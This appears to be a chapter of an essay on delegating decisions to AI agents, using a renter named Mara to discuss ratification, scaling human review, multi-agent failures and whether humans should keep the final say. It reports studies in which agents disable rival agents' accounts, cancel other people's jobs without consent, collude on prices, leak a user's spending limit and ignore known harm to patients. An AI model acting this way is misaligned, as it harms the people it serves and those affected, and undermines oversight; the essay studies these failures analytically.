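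DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal must know all the material facts to ratify an agent's act. If the flat-finder hid a two-year minimum stay from Mara, her acceptance would not be an effective ratification. Her consent must also clearly refer to the act in question. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and kept the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other side's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. A Colorado appeals court held that it did not clearly do so.

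In most legal systems, a principal also has to ratify the whole transaction or none of it. Mara can't keep the flat and strike out the two-year stay, since the landlord never agreed to let the flat without it. If she ratified the lease, she would become answerable for how the flat-finder obtained it, including any lies he told about her salary.

Ratification takes effect from the date of the original act. DeMott points out that this gives the principal something like a financial option. Mara could wait to see whether a cheaper flat turned up, then ratify the old lease if none did, and the landlord would carry the risk. American law limits this advantage by letting the landlord withdraw before she ratifies, which English law does not allow. German law lets him demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence after that as a refusal.

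Harris concludes in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* that American law may also treat a principal as having ratified her agent's act if she knows the material facts and waits too long to object. The same can happen if she keeps the benefits, for instance by moving in.

These rules developed for human agents. Mara's software is legally her instrument, so a landlord might argue that its acceptance was already hers and left nothing to ratify. She would be safer if everyone understood from the start that its agreements were provisional, as many treaties are until governments ratify them.

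### Signature and ratification in treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, lets a state authorize a representative to negotiate a treaty without authorizing them to commit the state to it. The state gives the representative a document called *full powers*, which may cover negotiating the treaty, settling its text, expressing the state's consent to be bound, or some combination.

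Under Article 12, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's official gazette, a representative's signature binds the state only if the treaty gives it that effect, the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it would, or the state made that intention clear in the full powers or during the negotiation. A representative can also sign *ad referendum*, meaning subject to confirmation, and the signature becomes a full one once the state confirms it. Many treaties then need ratification, a further act by which the state agrees to be bound.

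Those asked to ratify an agent's act can refuse. President Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles and signed it in 1919, but the Senate refused its consent, so the United States never became a party.

Treaty ratification resembles ratification in agency law mainly in that the principal decides last. Nobody has exceeded their authority, because both sides know that the signature is provisional. The treaty normally binds the state only once it has entered into force, not from the date of signature. In the meantime, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join.

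### Bargaining for Mara without binding her

Mara can give her agent similar powers. In its first message to a landlord, the agent says that it is an AI system negotiating for her and that nothing binds her until she signs a written lease. It can then bargain over every term and draft the complete lease, but it has no key or password that would let it sign. It sends her the lease with a list of what it conceded and gained. If she doesn't sign by Sunday evening, the draft lapses.

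The warning to the landlord matters as much as the missing key, because without it he could read "we accept" as an acceptance. German law supports the arrangement. Under section 154 of the Civil Code, if the parties have agreed to put their contract in writing, in case of doubt there is no contract until they have done so.

A landlord may reasonably dislike these terms. If he promises to hold the flat until Sunday, he is committed and Mara is not, which is the one-sided option that DeMott describes. He could ask for a shorter deadline or keep showing the flat. Mara would then have a smaller chance of getting it, but she would still not be committed.

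The greater difficulty is that a finished deal is hard to refuse. By Saturday night the landlord has taken €50 off the rent, the agent has exchanged thirty messages with him, and the three other flats she liked have gone. Refusing would mean starting the search again, so she may sign a lease with a two-year minimum stay that she would have rejected on Monday. DeMott recognises a similar problem in agency law, where a principal may ratify an agent's act to avoid a greater loss without fully accepting it.

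Mara can reduce this pressure by letting the agent bargain freely over the rent but requiring it to show her any change to the length of the lease before agreeing to it, even provisionally. If it asked her about the two-year lease on Tuesday, while the other three flats were still available, she could easily turn it down.

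## Many agents and more decisions than people can review

Mara has one agent, so she can at least choose which of its messages to read closely. A letting agency might run fifty agents that answer enquiries, vet applicants and draft leases. If each one asks for approval 200 times a day, the staff face 10,000 requests. At 20 seconds a request, reviewing them takes about 56 hours a day, or seven people working eight hours each without a break. Twice as many agents would need twice as many reviewers, which would use up much of the saving the agency wanted from agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the ways such systems fail.

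### Samples, flags and policies

An agency with one reviewer has to let most actions go ahead unseen. Suppose she can check 500 a day, which takes her nearly three hours, and that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, or about ten a day. If she picks the 500 at random, the chance that they include at least one harmful action is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

Over ten working days she checks 5,000 actions and the chance rises above 99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that the agents have a recurring fault, but a poor way to stop any particular harm. She looks at one action in twenty, so about 95% of harmful actions go ahead even if she recognises every one she sees. Even if all 500 actions in a sample turn out to be harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 60 harmful actions a day.

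Her time is better used if an automated check chooses the 500 actions she reviews. If it flags eight of the ten harmful actions along with 492 harmless ones, she sees eight harmful actions a day instead of one every other day. But more than 98% of what she sees is still harmless, so fatigue remains a problem. The other two harmful actions never reach her, and they may well be of a kind the check's designers did not think of.

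She could instead spend the three hours on the agents' rules, such as whether they may reject applicants without payslips. One such decision can cover hundreds of actions, and she can take her time over it and ask a colleague. But a mistake in a rule affects just as many. If the payslip rule excludes self-employed people, every agent will reject them until somebody notices, and a random sample is a good way to catch that. So it makes sense to set rules, sample to see how they work, and reserve flags for actions that could do serious harm before the next sample.

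### Many signatures and one judgement

The agency could hire seven reviewers and still not get seven independent opinions. If their agents all run on the same model and the reviewers mostly accept what the agents propose, the judgement behind the seven signatures comes largely from that model.

In the trial of analysts, a coin flip decided which side each person's agent took, and the analysts followed their agents on questions of method 86% of the time. At that rate, if twenty analysts had agents that all leaned the same way, about 17 would choose the same method. Twenty people who judged independently, with no preference either way, would agree that strongly only about once in 390 times. A board that saw the result would therefore take it as excellent evidence, even though the agreement came from one model's leaning. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that many teams using one model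 could produce a false consensus, and that this could even weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. The trial's agents had hidden instructions, and agents without them may produce less agreement.

Agents can make the same choices even when nobody tells them what to prefer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They adopted the same tactic of retrying up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different information and run on different companies'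 models, but still much less than among people.

When many agents make the same choice, the result can be bad even if each choice is reasonable. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could send requests to two resources, A and B. A could complete six jobs and B two, so a group had to split its requests between them to finish all eight. The researchers showed each agent a number. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups on a model called Sol sent every request to A and finished six jobs. The other seven groups sent at most two requests to A and finished between two and four jobs. The researchers then rearranged the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. The total number of requests to A hardly changed (158 instead of 160, out of 216), but nine groups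 now finished all eight jobs.

The danger for Mara is that fifty landlords' agents all judge her application the same way. Suppose she spent seven months between jobs caring for her father. Fifty human landlords would probably disagree about whether that matters, and she needs only one who thinks it doesn't. But if their agents all treat the gap as a bad sign and each landlord approves the rejection, all fifty will turn her down.

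Giving the agents different information helps only if they use it. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as which property to buy, among four agents so that the facts they all had favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups using the other models tested did so in 17% to 36%.

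### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also fail because each one does only its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

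Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a budget of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 people. No software could catch 27 cases and stay within that budget, so the agents had to choose between saving more lives and spending less money.

Each team had a project manager agent, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. On Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the teams' software than with software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and 5 or less on the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading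 misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data. When they found that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all models, a single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, found harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts, and the same analysis explained less of the gap on the news task.

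The attempts to close the gap matter to anyone who hopes to supervise a team by approving its parts. Requiring a reviewer to approve every part did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The team did better when the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system and let that programmer change anyone's work. The most reliable remedy also had the manager write a safety specification, which seems to have helped separately by making the agents more cautious.

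The study covers only Anthropic's models, and it uses a single agent's behaviour as its standard, though that agent may not strike the right balance between lives and money. Neither a team of agents nor a single agent seems the right one to decide that balance. A hospital would want to know that its two goals conflict and to choose between them itself, but a person who approved the eight parts one by one would probably never learn of the conflict.

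### When each person has their own agent

The agents in those teams at least shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and draw on the same limited resource. They tested five models in 77 scenarios of four kinds, and compared a single *coordinator* that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the team's agents could message one another.

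| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of work finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| A queue for releasing software | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| A full clinic calendar, with patients' details arriving in pieces | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% / 70% | 60% / 45% |

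In the fourth kind of scenario, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often ordered too soon. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read the message when it ordered. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed bookings, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it.

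Mara could easily be the person with the request. Her agent could represent her accurately and her message could arrive, but the booking would still not reflect her request if another person's agent had already paid. Agents also misrepresented people. On both of Anthropic's models, an agent made an unfounded claim about someone in more than half of the team episodes, according to an AI judge whose ratings nobody had checked against human ones.

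A coordinator that served both Mara and a rival for the same flat could not be loyal to both, so these results don't show that everyone should share one agent. Most of the scores also measure what the group gets, which can rise at one person's expense. In the budget scenarios, agents on the OpenAI and Alibaba models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, and those episodes usually scored higher. Instructions can also close the gap between separate agents and a coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to fob off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call, Opus 5's teams succeeded 95% of the time and overtook the coordinator.

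The problem can get worse when people's instructions contradict each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they killed one another's processes and disabled one another's accounts. With two older models, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up and asked for a human. When one agent won by force, that agent rather than a person decided which language the program would use.

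### Agents that bargain with one another

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which people delegated entire purchases to AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without checking in, and the volunteers returned only to swap the goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used its strongest model at the time for everyone, and the other two set stronger models against weaker ones.

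The stronger models got better deals, and the people who got worse deals did not notice, because each of them saw a completed sale at a plausible price and could not see the price a better agent would have got. Asking them to approve each deal would not have solved the problem. Mara can reject a rent of €1,380 if she thinks it is too high, but she cannot tell from the offer that a stronger agent would have got €1,310.

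In a small example from Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an agent revealed its user's spending limit. The agent offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls and said in the same message that its user had allowed it one purchase under $5.

Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic put between three and eight sellers' agents in a pricing game, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. If landlords' agents did this, Mara would face the same high rent everywhere, although no landlord had decided to fix rents. A landlord who approved every lease in person would see only that his own flat had let at a good price.

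### Why people may give up approval

Even someone who wants to approve every lease may lose flats by taking the time to do so. Suppose Mara and another renter, Tomas, want the same flat, and the landlord's system gives it to whoever accepts first. The flat is worth 10 to either of them if they check the lease before accepting, but only 8 on average if their agent accepts at once, because some leases hide a charge like the one for Ms Krüger's furniture. Losing the flat is worth 0. If both use the same method, each has an even chance of getting the flat.

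| | Tomas approves first | Tomas's agent accepts at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara approves first** | 5 each | Mara 0, Tomas 8 |
| **Mara's agent accepts at once** | Mara 8, Tomas 0 | 4 each |

If Tomas's agent waits for his approval, Mara does better by letting her agent accept at once (8 instead of 5). If his agent accepts at once, she does better by doing the same (4 instead of 0). Tomas is in the same position, so they both give up approval and expect 4, although they would both prefer that everyone keep it and expect 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

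The pressure to drop approval grows with the number of renters. Let V be the value of a checked flat, v the value of an unchecked one and n the number of people who want it. If everyone keeps approval, each expects V/n. If one renter drops it, that renter gets the flat and expects v, so a renter gains by dropping it whenever v is greater than V/n. Suppose V is 10 and unchecked leases are so bad that v is only 2. With two renters, Mara has no reason to drop approval as long as Tomas keeps it, since she expects 5 with approval and 2 without it. With ten renters, she expects only 1 if everyone keeps approval, so she is tempted to let her agent accept without her. If all ten do the same, each expects 0.2. The pressure disappears only if an unchecked lease is on average worse than no flat, or if the landlord does not reward speed.

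Anthropic predicts that some institutions will become agent-only because agents outcompete people on speed or cost. The renters' case shows how this could happen without anybody wanting it.

A shared delay can change the payoffs if it also removes the reward for being first. Suppose the rental site collects acceptances until eight in the evening and then draws one at random. With two renters, Mara expects 5 if she has checked the lease and 4 if she hasn't, whatever Tomas does, so approval becomes the better choice for both. A rule requiring human approval would be much harder to enforce than the draw, because it would depend on whether Mara read the lease or her agent clicked the button, which the site cannot verify. Sites could test rules like the draw in simulated markets before imposing them on real renters. Microsoft's open-source *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025)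 already lets agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade.

Somebody must have the power to make the rule. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A rental site can impose an evening draw on everyone who uses it. If landlords and agents deal by e-mail, only a law could impose one. Even a site could lose landlords in a hurry to a competitor without the delay, which would put the sites in the same position as Mara and Tomas. The delay also hurts renters who need a room tonight. The site could exempt rooms that are free the same day, though some landlords would then advertise every room that way.

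## Whether a human should always have the final say

An evening draw can stop renters from giving up approval just to be quick, but it doesn't settle whether Mara should keep the right to approve. Her agent may already judge leases better than she does. The letting agency whose software vets her faces the same question, but its decisions are about other people. The four main arguments for leaving the final say to a human justify different amounts of human involvement.

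### Correcting errors

The most familiar argument concerns mistakes:

1. AI systems sometimes make serious mistakes.
2. A person with the final say can stop some of them.
3. The harm she prevents is greater than the harm she causes by stopping good actions.
4. So a person should have the final say.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered that the alarm was false only by comparing different warning systems.

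The third premise gets harder to satisfy as AI improves. Suppose the agency's software decides 950 of 1,000 applications correctly, and a reviewer catches 30 of its 50 mistakes. She improves the result if she wrongly overturns fewer than 30 of the correct decisions. If better software makes ten mistakes and she still catches 60% of them, she has to wrongly overturn fewer than six of the 990 correct decisions to improve the result, so she could easily make it worse even if she helped with the old software.

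That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 1980 a needless check did little harm, while acting on the false alarm could have started a nuclear war, so thousands of needless checks would have been worth doing to catch one such error. The argument is therefore strongest when a mistake would be grave and a refusal would do little harm. The reviewer also needs her own information, which the staff in 1980 had because they could compare several warning systems.

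In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue for human checks even if AI is more accurate than human researchers. They point out that such an AI might still fail in a new field or pursue goals other than ours. Ruling out both problems requires a check that doesn't rely wholly on the AI itself.

### Making one's own choices

Another argument would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake. Its first premise is that some choices are worth making oneself whatever the result, as many people feel about naming a child or choosing a home. The second is that if someone else makes a choice for Mara, she has not made it. If both are true, she loses something when her agent picks a flat, even if she would have picked the same one.

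Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point about groups. Like the perfect predictor of Mara's votes, an AI system that could predict an election result with certainty would not make the election unnecessary, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They add that people form their values partly through deliberation, so the system may have no finished set of values to identify beforehand.

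But making choices takes time, and someone who insists on making all of them has less time for the choices she cares about. Mara may want to choose her flat but not her electricity supplier. She might even prefer to look after her father while someone else finds her a flat, which is also a choice about how to live.

This objection is right about most small decisions, but it assumes that Mara chooses what to delegate and can take it back. The argument therefore supports her having the final say over the delegation itself and over any decision she wants to make personally. It gives much weaker support for a human having the final say at the letting agency, because an employee there has no comparable interest in being the one who rejects Mara.

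### Answering to the people affected

The case for a human at the agency depends more on what it owes to applicants:

1. People whom a decision seriously affects are owed reasons, and someone they can hold to account.
2. Current AI systems cannot be held to account.
3. Only a person who had the final say can properly answer for a decision.
4. So a person should have the final say over decisions that seriously affect others.

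Heidari and Mohseni support the second premise. They observe that AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them the way a profession sanctions its members, although people can hold the systems' developers to account.

The third premise is more doubtful, because organisations often answer for results that no individual chose. The agency could publish its criteria, explain them to anyone who asks and compensate people it has treated wrongly, without having an employee decide each application. The law already makes the agency bear the consequences of what its software does.

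Mara, however, may need more than a general explanation. If the software rejects her because of the seven months she spent caring for her father, she needs someone who can listen to the reason for the gap and change the result. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes contestability one of five conditions for legitimate delegation, meaning that people can effectively interrupt, revise or refuse what an agent does. Mateescu is writing about the agent's own users, but applicants need contestability at least as much because they never chose the agent.

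A right of appeal would meet that need without a human decision in every case. Reviewing 1,000 applications for 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. If 20 rejected applicants appeal, a reviewer could spend nearly 17 minutes on each appeal in the same total time. But some people will not know they can appeal, or will be too busy looking for somewhere else to live to do it. For decisions as serious as an eviction, it seems better to have a person decide before anything happens.

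### Keeping the ability to take control back

One argument for having people keep making decisions is that they may one day have to take a task back, because the agent fails, its provider withdraws it, or its aims turn out to be wrong. They can do this only if somebody still has the skill and the practical power, and both can fade if people never decide anything. Mateescu's fifth condition, that delegation preserve people's practical capacities, reflects the same concern. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never explains why, so nobody could carry on if it were taken away.

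They also consider the objection that people lose skills all the time without disaster. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates. They reply that understanding is a matter of degree and that a community can share it among its members, provided that the community can still explain and challenge its results and teach newcomers to do so.

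That reply seems right, but it weakens the case for giving a human the final say in every decision. An agency could maintain its staff's skills by having them vet one application in twenty without the software. Practical power is harder to preserve. If every landlord deals only with AI agents that answer within seconds, Mara may know the market perfectly and still be unable to rent a flat without one.

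### The burden and the blame

Giving a human the final say also has drawbacks, including delay. Heidari and Mohseni discuss the objection that if AI could find a cure years sooner, insisting on human-led research would lead to avoidable deaths. They answer that doctors can use a treatment that works in clinical trials while researchers are still finding out why it works, as happened with general anaesthesia and lithium. They also concede that in an extreme emergency speed may matter more than understanding. Their answer is convincing for medicine because clinical trials test a drug independently of whoever discovered it. Many other decisions, such as choosing between two tenants based on who will pay the rent, have no such test before someone has to act.

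Someone also has to do the work of deciding. For Mara it means evenings reading leases, and for the letting agency with fifty agents it meant seven full-time reviewers. A rule that a human must always decide would be hardest on people with the least time, who may also have the most to gain from an agent.

Requiring human oversight can also give false reassurance. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The agency could proceed only after the public had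 reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

This is a strong objection to treating a reviewer as proof of safety, but it does not support letting the algorithm run alone, because Green's proposal would probably keep some algorithms out of use.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described how the reviewer can become a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, although she had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. If the agency's software turns out to reject applicants with foreign names, the agency can point to the employee who approved each letter, even though she had 20 seconds per letter and never saw the overall pattern.

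Elish's point counts against the argument from answerability when a human has the final say only formally. The remedy is to match blame to control, either by giving the employee enough time, information and authority to decide, or by holding the manager who set the pace responsible for the result.

### Delegating or taking advice

Economists have compared delegating a decision with asking for advice and then making the decision oneself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty.

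Ottaviani (2000) works through a simple case in *The Economics of Advice*. Suppose Mara will rent a flat of between 30 and 80 square metres. The size that suits her best, *x*, depends on prices and heating costs that only her agent knows. On a scale where 30 m² is 0 and 80 m² is 1, every value of *x* is equally likely, and her loss is the square of the gap between the size she rents and *x*. The agent's provider earns more from larger flats, so the agent aims for a larger size, *x* + *b*.

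If she delegates, her loss is always *b*². With *b* = 0.1, she gets a flat 5 m² too large and loses 0.01.

If she keeps the decision, she cannot learn *x* just by asking the agent. If she believed the figure, the agent would overstate it by 5 m², and if she then subtracted 5 m², it would add more. The agent's advice is therefore credible only if it is vague. With *b* = 0.1, it can credibly say only whether the best size is below or above 45 m², and she then chooses the middle of that range, 37.5 or 62.5 m². When the best size is exactly 45 m², the agent's preferred size is 50 m², which is equally far from both. So the agent does better by telling the truth whenever the best size is below or above that point.

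In general, each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so *N* different messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A range of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to her expected loss, and adding up the ranges gives

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

For *b* = 0.1 there are two ranges, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 is about 0.031, as the formula predicts. (Ottaviani's draft leaves out the square in the first term, which would give 0.052.)

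| Agent's bias | Mara delegates | She decides after taking advice | She delegates with a ceiling of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (5 m²) | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 (15 m²) | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

Mara's loss is larger by 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 4)/3 if she keeps the decision than if she delegates, and this difference is positive whenever *N* is at least 2. In this case, she should therefore delegate whenever she could learn anything from the agent's advice. With *b* = 0.3, the agent can't credibly tell her anything, so she picks 55 m² every time. This is slightly better for her than delegating and always getting a flat 15 m² too large. Keeping the decision becomes the better choice once the bias exceeds about 0.289.

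Delegating with a ceiling is better than both. The loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, because the agent can still use what it knows but can't choose the largest flats. This is a modest mathematical argument for mandates, although Mara has to know the agent's bias to set the ceiling exactly right.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, however, finds that a veto is better in a model where an agent may propose poor projects, if those projects are common enough and the veto leads the agent to drop them. For example, Mara's veto would be useful even when she didn't use it if it led her agent to stop offering her leases with compulsory furniture.

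### How AI differs from the economists' agent

The result depends on assumptions that often fail for AI agents, mainly that the agent gives advice strategically. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight language models, telling each the true state, its bias and how its payoff worked. The models mostly announced the true state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the possible information, compared with 18% for the most informative strategic advice. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

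If Mara knows that such an adviser always adds 5 m², she can subtract 5 m² and get exactly the right size, so she should keep the decision. But if she doesn't know about the bias and follows the advice, she loses *b*², the same as if she had delegated. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were in that position, since nobody had told them which side their agent favoured. The models may not stay frank, either. They did not play the strategic game unprompted, but when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges strategic advice should have, the reasoning models among them gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages.

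The model also assumes that Mara has no information of her own about *x*, but she knows how much furniture she has and how often her sister stays. If her own estimate is usually within 4 m², she does better by using it than by accepting a flat that is always 5 m² too large.

The model also assumes that the agent gains its knowledge without effort. *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) instead lets the agent choose how much effort to put into research. It finds that the principal often does better by taking advice than by delegating, partly because the principal can threaten to ignore an adviser who has not done enough research. The threat matters less with software, which has no obvious reason to search harder in response.

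Finally, the model leaves out any value Mara places on making the choice herself, which the mathematics can't determine. With *b* = 0.1, she loses about 0.021 more by deciding after strategic advice than by delegating, so she should decide herself if doing so is worth more to her than that.

### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned agent

Mara will seldom know her agent's bias exactly, and this uncertainty increases her expected loss from delegating. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bias is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The average bias is 0.095, and an agent known to have that bias would cause a loss of about 0.009. Her expected loss is 0.027, three times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the larger bias. A ceiling of 75 m² would reduce her expected loss to about 0.016.

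*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around this kind of uncertainty. In this framework, a principal deciding whether to delegate considers the agent's accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its *reach* (the range of problems and options open to it). Given her uncertainty about all three, she compares the outcomes she expects with and without the agent.

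In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows more, because he can first rule out one of the two values that are not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But his own payoff is hers plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box he should leave shut or leaves a good one unopened. He earns her only 1.92, and she should keep the decision. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a wider margin, because their total for Bob leaves out two of his successes.)

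The answer can reverse when the delegate has options that the person lacks. In another example, Alice and Bob reason identically and want the same thing, but she can choose among three boxes while he can also choose two better ones. Averaged over the boxes, she earns about 0.67 and he earns 1.9, so she would gain by letting him choose, even after paying him a moderate fee. Mara's agent can find flats that she would never have seen, but it can also get her into worse trouble than she could alone, for example by signing five leases in a minute.

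Herrmann and colleagues distinguish delegating some kinds of problem from *universal delegation*, a willingness to hand over any problem. They prove that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. Once the principal learned what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to share its preferences between any two acts. Delegating a limited class of decisions requires much less alignment, because the agent's mistakes within that class may be rare or minor.

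The framework assumes that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, which is only roughly true of people and AI systems. It also measures the result only by the principal's payoff. Alice's boxes harm nobody else, but the letting agency could gain from software that treats applicants unfairly, in which case maximising the agency's expected payoff would mean choosing that software.

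### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 tasks in total. People wanted the system to do the entire task in 15.0% of the 2,601 answers, none of it in 16.0%, and part of it in the rest.

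On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. Nearly a third of the answers about mental health rejected AI altogether, compared with about a tenth of those about travel.

People who trusted the AI agent more wanted more automation, by 0.47 of a point for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, but this difference was much smaller, at 0.08 of a point. This is some evidence that people value doing things themselves, though apparently not a dominant concern across everyday tasks.

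Participants also described how they would want the system to work. Wheeler and colleagues call the pattern they found "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps authority over important steps. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly asked for review, approval, choice or another form of control. Others may have taken control for granted, since the question was about how the AI should perform the task. The main scale doesn't measure who makes the final decision either, only who does the work. Someone can let an agent do nearly all the work on a lease and still decide whether to sign.

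The respondents knew more about AI than most people and were judging imaginary agents. Even a perfect survey could not settle whether an agency should let software reject tenants, because applicants have a claim to fair treatment whatever most people prefer. Preferences matter more in Mara's own affairs, where they help determine which choices she has good reason to make herself.

### Three positions

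Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed research and product marketing, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy but many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control and can override the agent.

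This is narrower than demanding that a human approve everything. An agent that could sign leases for Mara but not write code would be semi-autonomous on their scale, even if she never saw a lease before it took effect. Their evidence is mainly an analysis of what could go wrong. It supports limits and override systems but does not show that full autonomy would do more harm than good in every use.

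Herrmann and colleagues come closest to making accuracy decisive. They ask whether people can expect better results if they hand a decision over, so a well-informed agent can deserve delegation despite some misalignment. Alignment still matters because it affects the results, but their framework gives no separate weight to who makes the choice.

Heidari and Mohseni reserve some decisions for people even if AI would decide better. In science, these include which questions matter and what the findings mean for society. AI can make many routine choices, provided that people set the standards, can explain why they adopt the AI's choices, and keep real authority to reject them. Anyone who overrides the AI should do so openly, so that others can contest the decision.

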